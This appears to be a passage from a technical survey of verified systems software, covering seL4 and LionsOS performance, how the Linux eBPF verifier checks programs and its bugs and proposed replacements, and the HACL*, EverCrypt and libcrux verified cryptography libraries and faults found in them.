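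One reason for the speed is that work accumulates under load. While the driver handles one packet, others arrive, so a component may process two dozen before the next switch. Heiser and colleagues attribute most of the speed to simplicity. Each component does one job, using a fixed policy chosen for the device, without general-purpose layers.

The results are strong for this kind of workload, but Heiser's group built LionsOS, and Linux has the overhead of supporting many kinds of machine and program. LionsOS was weaker at handling files. It took far longer than Linux to close them, and it became slower than Linux when a program opened and read more than five files from one directory, because it doesn't cache directory contents. LionsOS also uses the kernel's mixed-criticality configuration to budget processor time. The proof of that configuration was unfinished when the team took its measurements,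 so the kernel that outperformed Linux was not fully verified.

### The case that IPC still matters

Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion after running HongMeng on phones, cars and routers. With all system services isolated in separate programs, a router made an average of 600 IPC calls a second, a car 7,000 and a phone 41,000. At the 1,439 cycles per round trip measured on the Raspberry Pi, the phone's calls take about 59 million cycles a second, or 3 per cent of a 2 GHz core. That share is small, but it excludes the time spent refilling the cache and the delay to a user waiting for an application to open.

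Page faults show the delay best. A program that touches a file page not yet in its memory must wait for it, so the system cannot batch these requests as LionsOS batches packets. In HongMeng's isolated version, the memory manager had to ask the file system for the page, and handling a fault took 7,092 cycles, compared with 3,432 on Linux. Merging the two services into one program reduced this to 5,290 cycles, and letting them share a single record of which pages were in memory reduced it further to 3,785. The shared record saved nearly as much as the merger, which supports the HongMeng team's view that IPC speed is only part of the problem.

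Chen and colleagues also found that using capabilities to manage page tables outside the kernel, as seL4 does, made faults on ordinary program memory 3.4 times slower than on Linux. They therefore moved some of this work back into the kernel and merged or moved other services in ways that weaken isolation, especially on phones.

Heiser and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that IPC is still a bottleneck. The results apply to embedded systems whose components are fixed in advance, and the group says it is not yet aiming at phones or cloud servers. On a phone, unpredictable applications compete for memory, and no one has shown that a system built on seL4 would match Linux there.

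### Building on a kernel that does so little

seL4 has no file system, no network support and almost no device drivers, and it leaves memory allocation to user programs. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes". He reports that designing a good, fast system on it takes expertise that is slow to acquire and rare. Most successful deployments involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of his university, and some projects appear to have been abandoned after a few years.

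Ready-made systems such as LionsOS and the commercial Kry10 now supply much of what seL4 lacks, though LionsOS suits only systems whose components are known in advance.

The LionsOS driver for the network controller on NXP's i.MX8 chip has 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver less than 18 months after writing her first program. But the driver only translates between one device and a standard interface, and leaves other work to separate components. It can't read the packets, because seL4 gives it no access to the memory that holds them.

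Other components share the device among programs, decide who may send when, translate addresses and keep the processor's caches consistent with memory. Another driver handles clock and pin settings. On a different board, the Odroid-C4, the LionsOS network driver has 397 lines. The components that share the device and copy its packets add 361, and the library for passing data between them adds 140. The total of 898 lines is still far smaller than the 10,678 of the Linux driver for that board. The network protocols are in a separate library of 16,280 lines. Each application includes its own copy, which seL4 prevents from harming other applications.

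Some of the difficulty shifts to the signalling between components. If one component goes to sleep just as another adds a packet to their shared queue, both may wait forever. Heiser and colleagues modelled their components and used an automatic tool, SPIN, to check that no such deadlock was possible.

Rewriting every driver is impractical. Chen and colleagues needed fewer than 20 drivers for routers but more than 700 for phones and cars, and estimated that rewriting those would take over 5,000 person-years. LionsOS can instead run a Linux driver inside a virtual machine. Adapting one takes a few days, and a trimmed-down Linux for a storage driver needs only 12 MiB of memory at run time. But access to the device is slower, and a fault anywhere in that copy of Linux can stop the driver working. Heiser advises against using such drivers for safety-critical devices.

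Existing applications are another obstacle. Chen and colleagues found that a subset of the standard Unix functions was not enough for phones, where applications are distributed as compiled binaries that use Linux's system calls. HongMeng therefore reproduces Linux's full interface.

Users also have to wait for proofs of new features, such as multicore support, or use those features unverified. The mixed-criticality configuration is slower too, though only slightly for IPC. On the Cortex-A57, a call takes 434 cycles instead of 419, but on the RISC-V board, sending a notification takes 3,994 cycles instead of 1,177, according to the November 2026 figures for seL4.

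Companies have put seL4 into products despite these drawbacks. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since launching the ONVO L60 in 2024, and MEP has built it into SureVoice, an air-to-ground communication system. Heiser also reports its use in autonomous aircraft and national security systems. The seL4 Foundation's website runs on LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. In 2025 Heiser and colleagues still wrote that seL4 was not widely deployed, and blamed its low-level interface. By then HongMeng, which gave up some isolation for speed and compatibility and has no proof of full functional correctness, was running on tens of millions of devices.

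## How the Linux eBPF verifier checks programs before they run

seL4's developers proved one program correct. The Linux verifier, a checker that has been part of the kernel since 2014, instead has to check every eBPF program that users load into the running system, and the kernel runs only those that pass as safe. Engineers use eBPF for networking, security and performance monitoring.

*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists five safety properties. A program may access only memory the kernel allows it to use, must treat data as the right type, must release every lock or other resource it acquires, must stop, and must not overflow the kernel's stack. A program can satisfy all five and still be incorrect, for example a packet filter that drops the wrong packets.

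### Following every path

Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust. A compiler translates them into bytecode, instructions for a simple machine with eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10. After the verifier accepts the bytecode, the kernel usually translates it into machine code.

The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes two passes. The first checks only the jumps and rejects, for example, programs with unreachable instructions. The second simulates every path from the first instruction. It uses abstract interpretation, the technique behind Astrée, running the program on descriptions of values instead of actual values.

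Each register's description starts with a type. When the program begins, r1 points to the context, a structure describing the event that triggered the program, such as a packet's arrival, and r10 points to the program's stack. The program must write to any other register before reading it. A register can hold a plain number or a particular kind of pointer, such as one to a packet or to an entry in a map, a table where eBPF programs keep data. Looking up a map entry gives the type "map value or null", and the program must compare the result with null before using it as a pointer. Adding two pointers gives a plain number, which the program cannot use to read memory.

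For each number, the verifier tracks the smallest and largest possible values, both signed and unsigned, for the full 64 bits and for the lower 32. It also keeps a tristate number, or tnum, which records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. If a program reads one byte from memory, the top 56 bits are 0, the other 8 are unknown, and the range is 0 to 255. If it then multiplies the byte by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3,570 and the lowest bit is known to be 0, because 14 is even.

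The verifier narrows these descriptions at conditional jumps. If r1 lies between 5 and 15 and the program tests `r1 > 10`, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on the path where the test is true and 5 to 10 on the path where it is false.

The verifier also uses each kind of record to tighten the other, though not always as far as possible. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the range 10 to 14 and the tnum 1x0x, which stands for 8, 9, 12 or 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both. The verifier lowers the upper limit to 13, the tnum's largest value, but leaves the lower limit at 10, so the range still includes 10 and 11, which are impossible.

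### Reading one byte of a packet

The following program tries to return byte 12 of a network packet, counting from 0. Offset 76 of the context holds the address of the packet's first byte, and offset 80 holds the address just past its last byte.

```
1: r2 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 76)     r2: packet pointer, 0 bytes safe to read
2: r3 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 80)     r3: end of packet
3: r0 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 12)      rejected: invalid access to packet
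4: exit
```

The packet might be shorter than 13 bytes, in which case line 3 would read memory beyond it. Adding a length check makes the program acceptable:

| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| 1: `r2 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 76)` | r2: packet pointer, offset 0, 0 bytes safe |
| 2: `r3 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 80)` | r3: end of packet |
| 3: `r4 = r2` | r4: packet pointer, offset 0, 0 bytes safe |
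| 4: `r4 += 13` | r4: packet pointer, offset 13 |
| 5: `r0 = 0` | r0: the number 0 |
| 6: `if r4 > r3 goto 8` | If the program does not jump, r2: 13 bytes safe |
| 7: `r0 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 12)` | r0: a number from 0 to 255 |
| 8: `exit` | r0 holds a return value, so this path is safe |

If the program does not jump at line 6, the packet is at least 13 bytes long. The verifier applies this bound to every pointer that shares r4's starting point, so bytes 0 to 12 become safe to read through r2. If the programmer had written 12 in line 4, only bytes 0 to 11 would be safe, and the verifier would reject line 7.

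The verifier still has to follow the other path, on which the program jumps from line 6 to line 8 and returns 0.

### Pruning

Each conditional jump can double the number of paths through a program. Twenty independent conditional jumps in a row give 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths, so following every one would be impractical even for short programs. *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) describes how the verifier avoids much of this work. The verifier saves its description of the registers and stack at certain instructions, such as those where two paths meet. If it reaches the same instruction again and the saved description covers the new one, it stops following that path. In a six-instruction example with one jump, this reduces the simulation from nine steps to six.

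In the packet program, the two paths meet at line 8. The first arrives with r0 between 0 and 255, and the second with r0 equal to 0, which the first already covers. The paths also differ in how many bytes are safe to read through r2, but the program never uses r2 again, so the difference does not matter. (The program is too short for the verifier to save a state there in practice, because it usually waits for at least two jumps and eight instructions.)

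In 2017 the verifier began ignoring registers that the program will not read again, a technique known as liveness tracking. Since 2019 it has also ignored the exact value of a number unless a safety check depends on it. In 2025 kernel developers rewrote the liveness analysis, first for registers and then for the stack.

### Limits and how kernels have relaxed them

Pruning does not always help, so the kernel also limits the verifier's work. Until 2019, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions. Linux 5.2, released that year, keeps this limit for programs that ordinary users load and lets the verifier explore up to one million instructions, according to the kernel documentation. The one-million limit counts every instruction the verifier simulates, including repeats on different paths, so a program of under 100 instructions can reach it if it contains twenty tests whose outcomes all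 matter later.

The *BPF Design Q&A* in the current Linux kernel documentation gives the same figures and a stack limit of 512 bytes. It also mentions limits on the number of successive branches, nested calls, maps and saved states, and says that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. The kernel developers promise that later kernel versions will accept every program that earlier ones accepted.

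Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops in 2019, but the documentation is out of date. One page still describes loops as disallowed by the verifier's first pass, and the other describes safe loops as an open question. Unlike tools for C that need a fixed bound in the source code, the verifier simulates the loop one iteration at a time until it ends. A loop that runs 20 instructions 100 times uses 2,000 of the one million instructions the verifier can simulate. For longer loops, the kernel provides the `bpf_loop` function, which runs a piece of the program a given number of times without requiring the verifier to simulate every iteration.

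`bpf_loop` is one of about 200 helper functions, through which eBPF programs use the rest of the kernel. A program may call only certain kernel functions, depending on its type. Helpers are ordinary kernel code that the verifier never examines; it checks only that the program passes them valid arguments. New features now usually come as kfuncs, kernel functions that developers expose to eBPF without promising to keep them unchanged. Kfuncs now also let eBPF programs allocate memory as they run.

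### Safe programs that fail

The verifier rejects some safe programs, as one would expect from Rice's theorem. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe one such program, which writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, with u between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it always ends by position 800.

The verifier tracks that the second record's starting position and length each lie between 0 and 800, but not that they always add up to 800. It adds the two upper limits, calculates that the record could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

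Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes that developers of eBPF projects, including the networking system Cilium, had made because the verifier rejected safe programs. The most common remedy was to split a program into smaller ones, which developers did in 27 cases. In 22 cases they had to get the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier would accept, and in 15 they changed the code to help the analysis. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier, and in one they reimplemented standard functions.

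In one Cilium program, the compiler copied a packet pointer with a 32-bit instruction. The copy was harmless, but the verifier treated it as a plain number and rejected the next read through it. Cilium's developers replaced one line of C with hand-written assembly to stop the compiler from using that instruction. Many eBPF programs pass only when compiled with a particular optimisation setting, because the verifier relies on the patterns that this setting produces.

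Error messages make such problems harder to solve because they report where the verifier stopped, which may be far from the cause. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) presents a tool that uses the verifier's log to find where the verifier lost information it needed. An AI model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on its first attempt with the tool, and 22 without it.

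Another solution is to restrict the programmer further. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) proposes small special-purpose languages in which every valid program compiles to bytecode that the verifier accepts. Programmers would then never see a verifier error, but each language would cover only one kind of task.

### When the verifier is wrong

Accepting an unsafe program is a more serious mistake than rejecting a safe one. *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (Sun and Su, 2024) explains that the verifier's conclusions may be wrong if a register can ever hold a value outside the set of values the verifier has tracked for it. Suppose the verifier calculates that an index lies between 0 and 15, but a flaw in its arithmetic means the index can be 300. The verifier will accept a read from a 16-byte buffer at that index, and the running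 program can then read kernel memory it should not have access to.

*Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites two errors in the verifier, CVE-2017-16995 and CVE-2020-8835. Both involved 32-bit values in 64-bit registers and allowed an ordinary user to take full control of the machine.

The kernel can also introduce errors after the verifier has finished, when it translates the program into machine code. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that this translation must preserve the behaviour that the verifier checked. Since the Hyperkernel paper, its first author, Luke Nelson, and his colleagues have applied automated proof to these translators.

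Linux once let ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF program, but Jia and colleagues report that the kernel and the major distributions have since moved away from this. One reason is that people keep finding bugs in the verifier. Another is Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors execute instructions before the test guarding them has finished. Even if a program checks a packet's length correctly, as in the example above, the processor may start reading beyond the end of the packet, leaving traces in the cache. New Spectre variants keep appearing, and preventing them all in the verifier would make programs much slower or break existing ones.

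The verifier now mainly protects the kernel from mistakes by administrators and the software they trust. This is a weaker guarantee than seL4's theorem, which covers malicious programs.

### Proving the range arithmetic

Researchers have verified the part of the verifier that calculates with numbers. Suppose a register holds 4 or 6, which is the tnum 01x0, and the program adds 2. The result is 6 (0110) or 8 (1000). Three of the bits can now be 0 or 1, so the best possible tnum is xxx0, which stands for every even number from 0 to 14. The verifier also records the range 6 to 8, and combining it with the tnum leaves only 6 and 8.

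A rule for adding tristate numbers (tnums) is sound if the result always includes the sum of any two numbers that the inputs describe. It is optimal if no narrower tnum would include all those sums. The 2021 paper on tristate numbers gave proofs of soundness and optimality for the kernel's tnum arithmetic. It also introduced a sound multiplication method that is faster than the old one, and Linux has adopted it.

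Agni, a tool from the same research group, checks the C code that the verifier uses to handle calculations and conditional jumps. For a jump, the narrowed description must include every value from the old description that passes the test. If a register lies between 5 and 15 and the test is `r1 > 10`, a narrowed range of 11 to 15 is correct, but 12 to 15 is wrong because it omits 11. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni has proved these operations sound for kernel versions up to 7.1-rc1.

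The requirement does not apply to a path that no value can take. Suppose register `r1` has a range of 0 to 15, but its tnum shows that it is exactly 15, and the program tests `r1 <= 10`. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the impossible path. It narrowed the range to 0 to 10, then used the tnum to raise the lower limit to 15, which left an empty range from 15 to 10. The verifier then discarded the register's range information and kept checking the path, so it could reject the program for something that would never happen.

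Faults of this kind persisted for more than three years. In one case, Cilium's valid programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its network connections. Agni's proofs were correct throughout, because the faults let no unsafe program through.

Vishwanathan and colleagues' remedy is to check, after each test, whether any value fits all the records. Because a tnum can have gaps, they wrote a function that jumps directly to the next number a tnum allows. For the range 5 to 11 and a tnum that allows only 4 and 12, the next allowed number after 5 is 12, which is outside the range, so the path is impossible and the verifier can drop it. They proved the function correct in Lean and with the SMT solver Z3, and Linux has adopted it. The complete check makes verification 1.48 per cent slower on average.

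These proofs cover only the arithmetic. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody has comprehensively verified the verifier itself, because it supports so many features and changes so much with every release.

### Better analysis and proofs from outside the kernel

In 2019, Elazar Gershuni and colleagues published PREVAIL, an alternative verifier that runs outside the kernel. It tracks the range of each register and the differences between pairs of registers. After the test `i < n`, for example, it records that i − n is at most −1, so it can accept an access to element i of a table with n elements even if it has no useful limit for n. Where two paths meet, PREVAIL merges their descriptions into one rather than following each path to the end, so ten tests in a row need ten merges instead of 1,024 paths. It also handles loops.

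Tracking differences alone would not be enough to check the 800-byte buffer example, which depends on a sum. Some analyses also track sums, but Cai and colleagues consider all such methods impractical inside the kernel because they are slow and need much more code.

The kernel could avoid doing this analysis if someone else supplied the argument. At a 2021 conference, researchers proposed freezing the verifier in the kernel and requiring applications to bring machine-checkable proofs. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of patches posted to the kernel's mailing list, took a more gradual approach, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). The existing verifier runs as before and asks for a proof only where it would otherwise reject the program. For the buffer, it needs to know that the following statement is impossible:

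```
0 ≤ u ≤ 800   and   u + (800 − u) > 800
```

BCF pauses the verifier and sends this statement to an SMT solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof that the statement is impossible, and the kernel checks the proof before continuing. The proof for this program has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. The main step cancels u against −u, but 20 steps only handle conversions between 32 and 64 bits. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, has the compiler produce the proofs in advance. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

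The kernel must trust BCF's proof checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C, but not the solver. When Cai's team began to formalise the checker, they found 13 bugs. Some rules did incorrect arithmetic, the checker accepted some kinds of step without checking them, and some code accessed memory out of bounds. The team showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, has a correctness proof in Lean, which also shows that its running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the size of its input. In tests on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every valid proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's rejected. It was 1.3 times as fast in the kernel. Keel still relies on the rest of the verifier to generate the right statement to be refuted, and nobody has proved that part correct.

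In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues require more work from the programmer, who annotates the C code much as a SPARK programmer would. Their tools verify the program outside the kernel and compile the annotations along with it, so a small checker only has to confirm the result.

### Replacing the verifier with safe Rust

Jia and others argued in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) that the verifier had become a liability because it was complex and full of bugs. They also argued that kernel developers kept adding helper functions to get around its limits, which moved work into unverified code.

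Jia and colleagues built Rex as an alternative that does not use the verifier. Programmers write kernel extensions in Rust without its unsafe features, and the Rust compiler enforces memory and type safety. Runtime checks cover what the compiler cannot guarantee. Rust checks each array index, a timer stops extensions that run too long, and code added by the compiler checks the stack before calls in extensions that use recursion. If a check fails, Rex releases the extension's locks and other resources and removes the extension from the kernel.

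To test Rex, the team rewrote BMC, an eBPF cache that speeds up the Memcached data store. In principle BMC needed only two programs, but its original developers had to split them into seven to satisfy the verifier.

| | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code for BMC | 513 | 326 |
| BMC requests per second on 8 cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |
| Running an empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
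| Taking and releasing a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |

Memcached alone handled 365,000 requests a second, so both versions made it more than five times as fast. The run-time checks had little effect on speed in this test, but BMC is only one program, and the researchers chose and rewrote it themselves. The difference in line counts may also come partly from comparing Rust with C, although the team argues that the same clean Rust code would not pass the eBPF verifier.

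Before a program runs, the verifier rejects it if it might run for ever. Rex stops such a program only after it has held up a processor for some time, and cannot stop extensions that run inside hardware interrupts. Rex also adds the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier, to the trusted computing base, along with 3,500 lines of its own Rust code, 360 of them unsafe. Its developers accept this partly because only administrators load extensions now. They presented Rex to kernel developers in December 2025. Rex and eBPF extensions can run side by side, and the team still considers eBPF suitable for small, simple extensions such as packet filters.

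## Verified cryptography written in F*

Cryptographic code already obeys many of the restrictions that seL4, SPARK and Hyperkernel impose. SHA-256, a common hash function, splits its input into 64-byte blocks and processes each block in exactly 64 rounds. It needs no heap, recursion or second thread. A public standard defines the correct output for every input, so nobody has to invent a specification.

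Mistakes in cryptographic code can expose the traffic of everyone who uses it. In *HACL∗* (2017), Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues counted 11 vulnerabilities reported in the OpenSSL library's core cryptographic routines since 2016. Six were memory errors, three were timing leaks and two were errors in arithmetic on large numbers.

A routine can leak a secret through its timing even if its output is always correct. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte authentication tag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. Each correct byte makes the check take slightly longer. An attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and go on to the second. Without measurement noise, 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts are enough to forge the tag, compared with up to 2^128 by guessing.

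Cryptographers want a proof of secret independence as well as functional correctness. Code is secret-independent if neither its branches nor the memory addresses it accesses depend on secret data. Secret independence does not close the hardware timing channels that seL4's time protection addresses.

### F* and Low*

F* is a functional programming language in which a type can include a logical condition. For example, a programmer can define a type of whole numbers between 0 and some prime. If a function is declared to return that type, F* has to prove that the result is always in range. It passes the resulting formulas to the SMT solver Z3, and the programmer supplies lemmas where Z3 can't prove them unaided.

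Low* is the part of F* that translates directly into C. Low* code uses machine integers, records and arrays, and its contracts state which arrays must exist and which must not overlap. It has no lists, unbounded integers, pointer arithmetic or casts between pointers and integers. HACL*, the library that Zinzindohoué and colleagues wrote in Low*, never allocates memory on the heap.

These restrictions apply only to the code that will run. Specifications and proofs can use all of F*, because the compiler, KaRaMeL (originally KreMLin), removes them before it produces C. KaRaMeL keeps the programmer's names and generates readable C, so a project such as Firefox can review and use the result without adopting F*. Protzenko, Zinzindohoué and colleagues proved on paper that the translation preserves the program's meaning and its resistance to side channels. They did not prove that the compiler implements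 the translation correctly.

### One multiplication in Curve25519

Curve25519 lets two parties agree on a shared key. Much of its work consists of multiplying numbers modulo the prime 2^255 − 19, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. In F*, the specification of this multiplication takes three lines:

```
let prime = pow2 255 - 19
type felem = e:int{0 <= e /\ e < prime}
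let fmul (e1:felem) (e2:felem) : felem = (e1 * e2) % prime
```

Ordinary processor registers hold only 64 bits, so HACL* splits each number into five pieces of 51 bits, called limbs. The limbs a0 to a4 represent this number:

```
a0 + 2^51·a1 + 2^102·a2 + 2^153·a3 + 2^204·a4
```

To multiply a by b, the code multiplies each limb of a by each limb of b, as in long multiplication. The product a1·b4 belongs at position 2^51 × 2^204 = 2^255. Dividing 2^255 by the prime leaves 19, so the code can instead add 19 × a1·b4 at the lowest position. The lowest column is then:

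```
r0 = a0·b0 + 19·(a1·b4 + a2·b3 + a3·b2 + a4·b1)
```

This adds up to 1 + 4 × 19 = 77 products. If every limb is below 2^54, each product is below 2^108 and r0 is below 77 × 2^108, or about 2^114.3, which fits in a 128-bit integer. The code keeps the lowest 51 bits of r0 and carries the rest to the next column. That carry is below 2^63.3, so it fits in a 64-bit word. If limbs could reach 2^55, the carry could reach 2^65.3, and a 64-bit word would silently drop its top bits.

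The 13 spare bits in each word let programmers postpone carries, which take time. Two limbs below 2^52 add up to less than 2^53, and two such sums add up to less than 2^54, which the code can safely multiply. If it adds two of these larger sums, it has to carry before multiplying. If the programmer forgets that carry, the code gives wrong answers only for rare inputs, which random tests are unlikely to hit.

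In simplified form, a contract for the Low* multiplication would be:

```
multiply (out, a, b)
  requires: the three arrays exist, and out overlaps neither a nor b
            every limb of a and b is below 2^54
  ensures:  nothing but out has changed
            eval(out) = fmul (eval(a)) (eval(b))
```

Here `eval` turns five limbs into the number they represent, modulo the prime. F* checks the precondition at every call, so it rejects a program that postpones a carry too long.

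HACL*'s code closely follows a fast C version by Adam Langley. In 2014 Langley reported that his code skipped a necessary reduction, and he gave up on proving it correct after existing tools failed even on addition. The HACL* proof rules out that mistake. It also showed that Langley's code did an unnecessary carry in each multiplication. Removing these carries saved about 3,400 cycles per key exchange and made HACL* about 2.2 per cent faster than the original.

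### Integers that a program cannot inspect

HACL* uses ordinary integers for public values, such as lengths and loop counters, and a separate type for keys and other data that might be secret. A program can add, shift and combine secret integers, but the type has no comparison that returns true or false. It also has no division, because division takes a variable amount of time on most processors. A program can turn an ordinary integer into a secret one but not the reverse. An `if` needs a true or false value and an array index needs an ordinary integer, so F* rejects code that branches on a key or uses part of it as an index.

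Programs still have to make choices that depend on secrets. HACL* offers an equality function that returns a secret integer, with all bits set to 1 if its inputs are equal and all bits set to 0 if they are not. The code can use this mask to choose between x and y:

```c
r = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

If x is 6 and y is 9, r is 6 when the mask is all ones and 9 when it is all zeros. The source code specifies the same operations in both cases.

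Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, the guarantee concerns two runs that differ only in their secrets. An attacker who can see the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access cannot tell the two runs apart. The guarantee does not cover power consumption or processors on which multiplication takes a variable time.

The type also rules out some fast techniques. Many AES implementations use secret values as table indices, which HACL*'s type system rejects. Tables of precomputed points speed up Ed25519 signatures, but HACL* omits them because they are difficult to use safely. Signing with HACL* took about 2.6 times as long as with libsodium, another cryptographic library.

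### What a compiler can undo

The C standard does not treat running time as part of a program's behaviour, so a compiler may change it. If a compiler recognises that the line with the mask chooses between two values, it may replace the line with a branch on the secret. Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges this problem in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He co-wrote HACL* and co-founded Cryspen, which builds verified cryptography. Cryspen tries to reduce the risk through careful coding but does not prove that its compiled programs resist side channels.

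CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, is one solution, and researchers have extended it to preserve secret independence. In 2017, a Curve25519 key exchange took 980,692 cycles when compiled with CompCert and 154,580 with GCC, mainly because CompCert had no 128-bit integers.

Developers can also avoid C. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library written entirely by language models. It consists of assembly code with Lean proofs that each routine is correct and runs in constant time. These proofs still depend on an accurate model of the processor.

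### HACL* and EverCrypt

HACL*'s first version had 801 lines of specification and 22,926 lines of Low* code and proof, which compiled to 7,225 lines of C. That is about 3.2 lines of Low* per line of C, compared with about 23 lines of proof per line of C in seL4's 2009 proof. Z3 automated much of the proof, but the type of program probably matters as much. Each algorithm stands alone or shares a small arithmetic library with a few others, so no invariant has to hold across all of HACL*.

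Simple algorithms such as SHA-2 and ChaCha20 took about one person-week each. Poly1305, Curve25519 and Ed25519, which need arithmetic on large numbers, took several person-months. F* could check the whole library in about two and a half hours.

Starting from new code also helped. Andrew Appel had earlier verified a C implementation of SHA-256 adapted from OpenSSL, which took about 9,000 lines of Coq. The HACL* version needed about 700 lines of F*, including the specification and the code. But Appel's method, unlike HACL*'s, works on existing C code.

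Zinzindohoué and colleagues compared speeds on an Intel Xeon processor, compiling all the C code with GCC. The figures below are cycles per byte for a 16 KB message, except those for Curve25519, which are cycles per key exchange.

| Algorithm | HACL* | OpenSSL, C | libsodium, C | OpenSSL, assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 13.43 | 16.11 | 12.00 | 7.77 |
| ChaCha20 | 2.87 with vector instructions, 6.37 without | 7.84 | 6.96 | 1.24 |
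| Poly1305 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.48 | 0.67 |
| Curve25519 | 154,580 | 358,764 | 162,184 | not given |

HACL* was about as fast as good hand-written C, but OpenSSL's assembly was 1.7 times as fast as HACL* for SHA-256 and 3.3 times as fast for Poly1305. On 32-bit machines, HACL*'s large-number arithmetic was about three times slower than code written for those machines.

EverCrypt, which many of the same researchers published in 2020, closed much of this gap by adding assembly. They wrote the assembly routines in Vale, a language for verified assembly, and proved them against the same specifications as the C. A program calls one function, and EverCrypt picks the best version for the processor. The library has more than 124,000 lines of specification, code and proof, which produce over 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 lines of assembly. Its developers reported that its versions of Curve25519 and AES-GCM,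 a common encryption method, matched or outperformed the best unverified ones.

According to Bhargavan, HACL* had grown to 245,000 lines of F* by 2026 and produced 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox and the Linux kernel use some of this code. Since version 3.12, Python has used HACL* for its built-in hash functions when OpenSSL's are unavailable. Mbed TLS, a library for small devices, includes Curve25519 code from Project Everest, the research collaboration that developed HACL*.

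Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, the team has twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found faults in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the generated code to different platforms, for example where processors store the bytes of a number in a different order.

### From Low* to Rust

Few programmers know Low*, and people who use the generated C can't easily change it without losing the proof. Developers therefore write the newer algorithms in Cryspen's libcrux library directly in Rust. A tool called hax translates a subset of Rust into F*, where engineers prove the code correct. Low* requires developers to write contracts about which arrays exist and which overlap, but Rust's ownership rules make these contracts unnecessary.

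libcrux includes ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are recent American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The library also contains HACL* code that another tool has translated into Rust. Cryspen's *libcrux library* promises proofs only for "large sections" of the code. In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, as it explained in *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), and it has since renamed itself pereq. Version 0.4 of hax can also send code to Lean, and Cryspen has used it to verify a version of SHA-3 for small devices.

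### Faults in libcrux and hpke-rs

In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different ML-DSA keys from the same seed on different Arm machines. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the security company Symbolic Software, then examined libcrux and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen faults in the two libraries:

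| Fault | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| Wrong SHA-3 results on some Arm processors | Outside the proofs |
| Byte-order error that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal | Outside the proofs |
| hpke-rs reuses a nonce, a number that must never repeat, after 2^32 messages | Outside the proofs |
| hpke-rs accepts public keys that force the shared secret to zero | Outside the proofs |
| ECDSA signatures have a second valid form | Outside the proofs |
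| Ed25519 key generation discards 5 of the seed's 256 random bits | Outside the proofs |
| One malformed message crashes the program | Outside the proofs |
| ML-DSA verification has a check that can never fail | Outside the proofs |
| ML-DSA verification misses a limit when decoding signatures | Outside the proofs |
| Wrong rounding constant in ML-KEM | Specification |
| Missing conversion step in ML-KEM encryption | Specification |
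| False lemma about the size of decoded numbers in ML-KEM | Proof |
| Model of an Intel multiplication instruction computes x × x instead of x × y | Model used in proofs |

The faults outside the proofs differ greatly in severity. Nonce reuse can expose messages, while losing 5 bits of a 256-bit key leaves 2^251 possible keys, still far too many to guess. Bitcoin requires a single form for each ECDSA signature, but the general ECDSA standard doesn't.

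Some of these faults were simple, including the one in libcrux's ML-DSA check. A verifier has to reject any signature containing a number that is too large, and for the smallest version of ML-DSA the limit is 131,072 − 78 = 130,994. libcrux doubled the 131,072, which made the limit 262,066. Because the signature format cannot represent numbers above 131,072, the check never rejected anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) traces the error to an edit in January 2025. A proof of the verifier against the standard would have exposed it, but Cryspen had not proved this part of the code.

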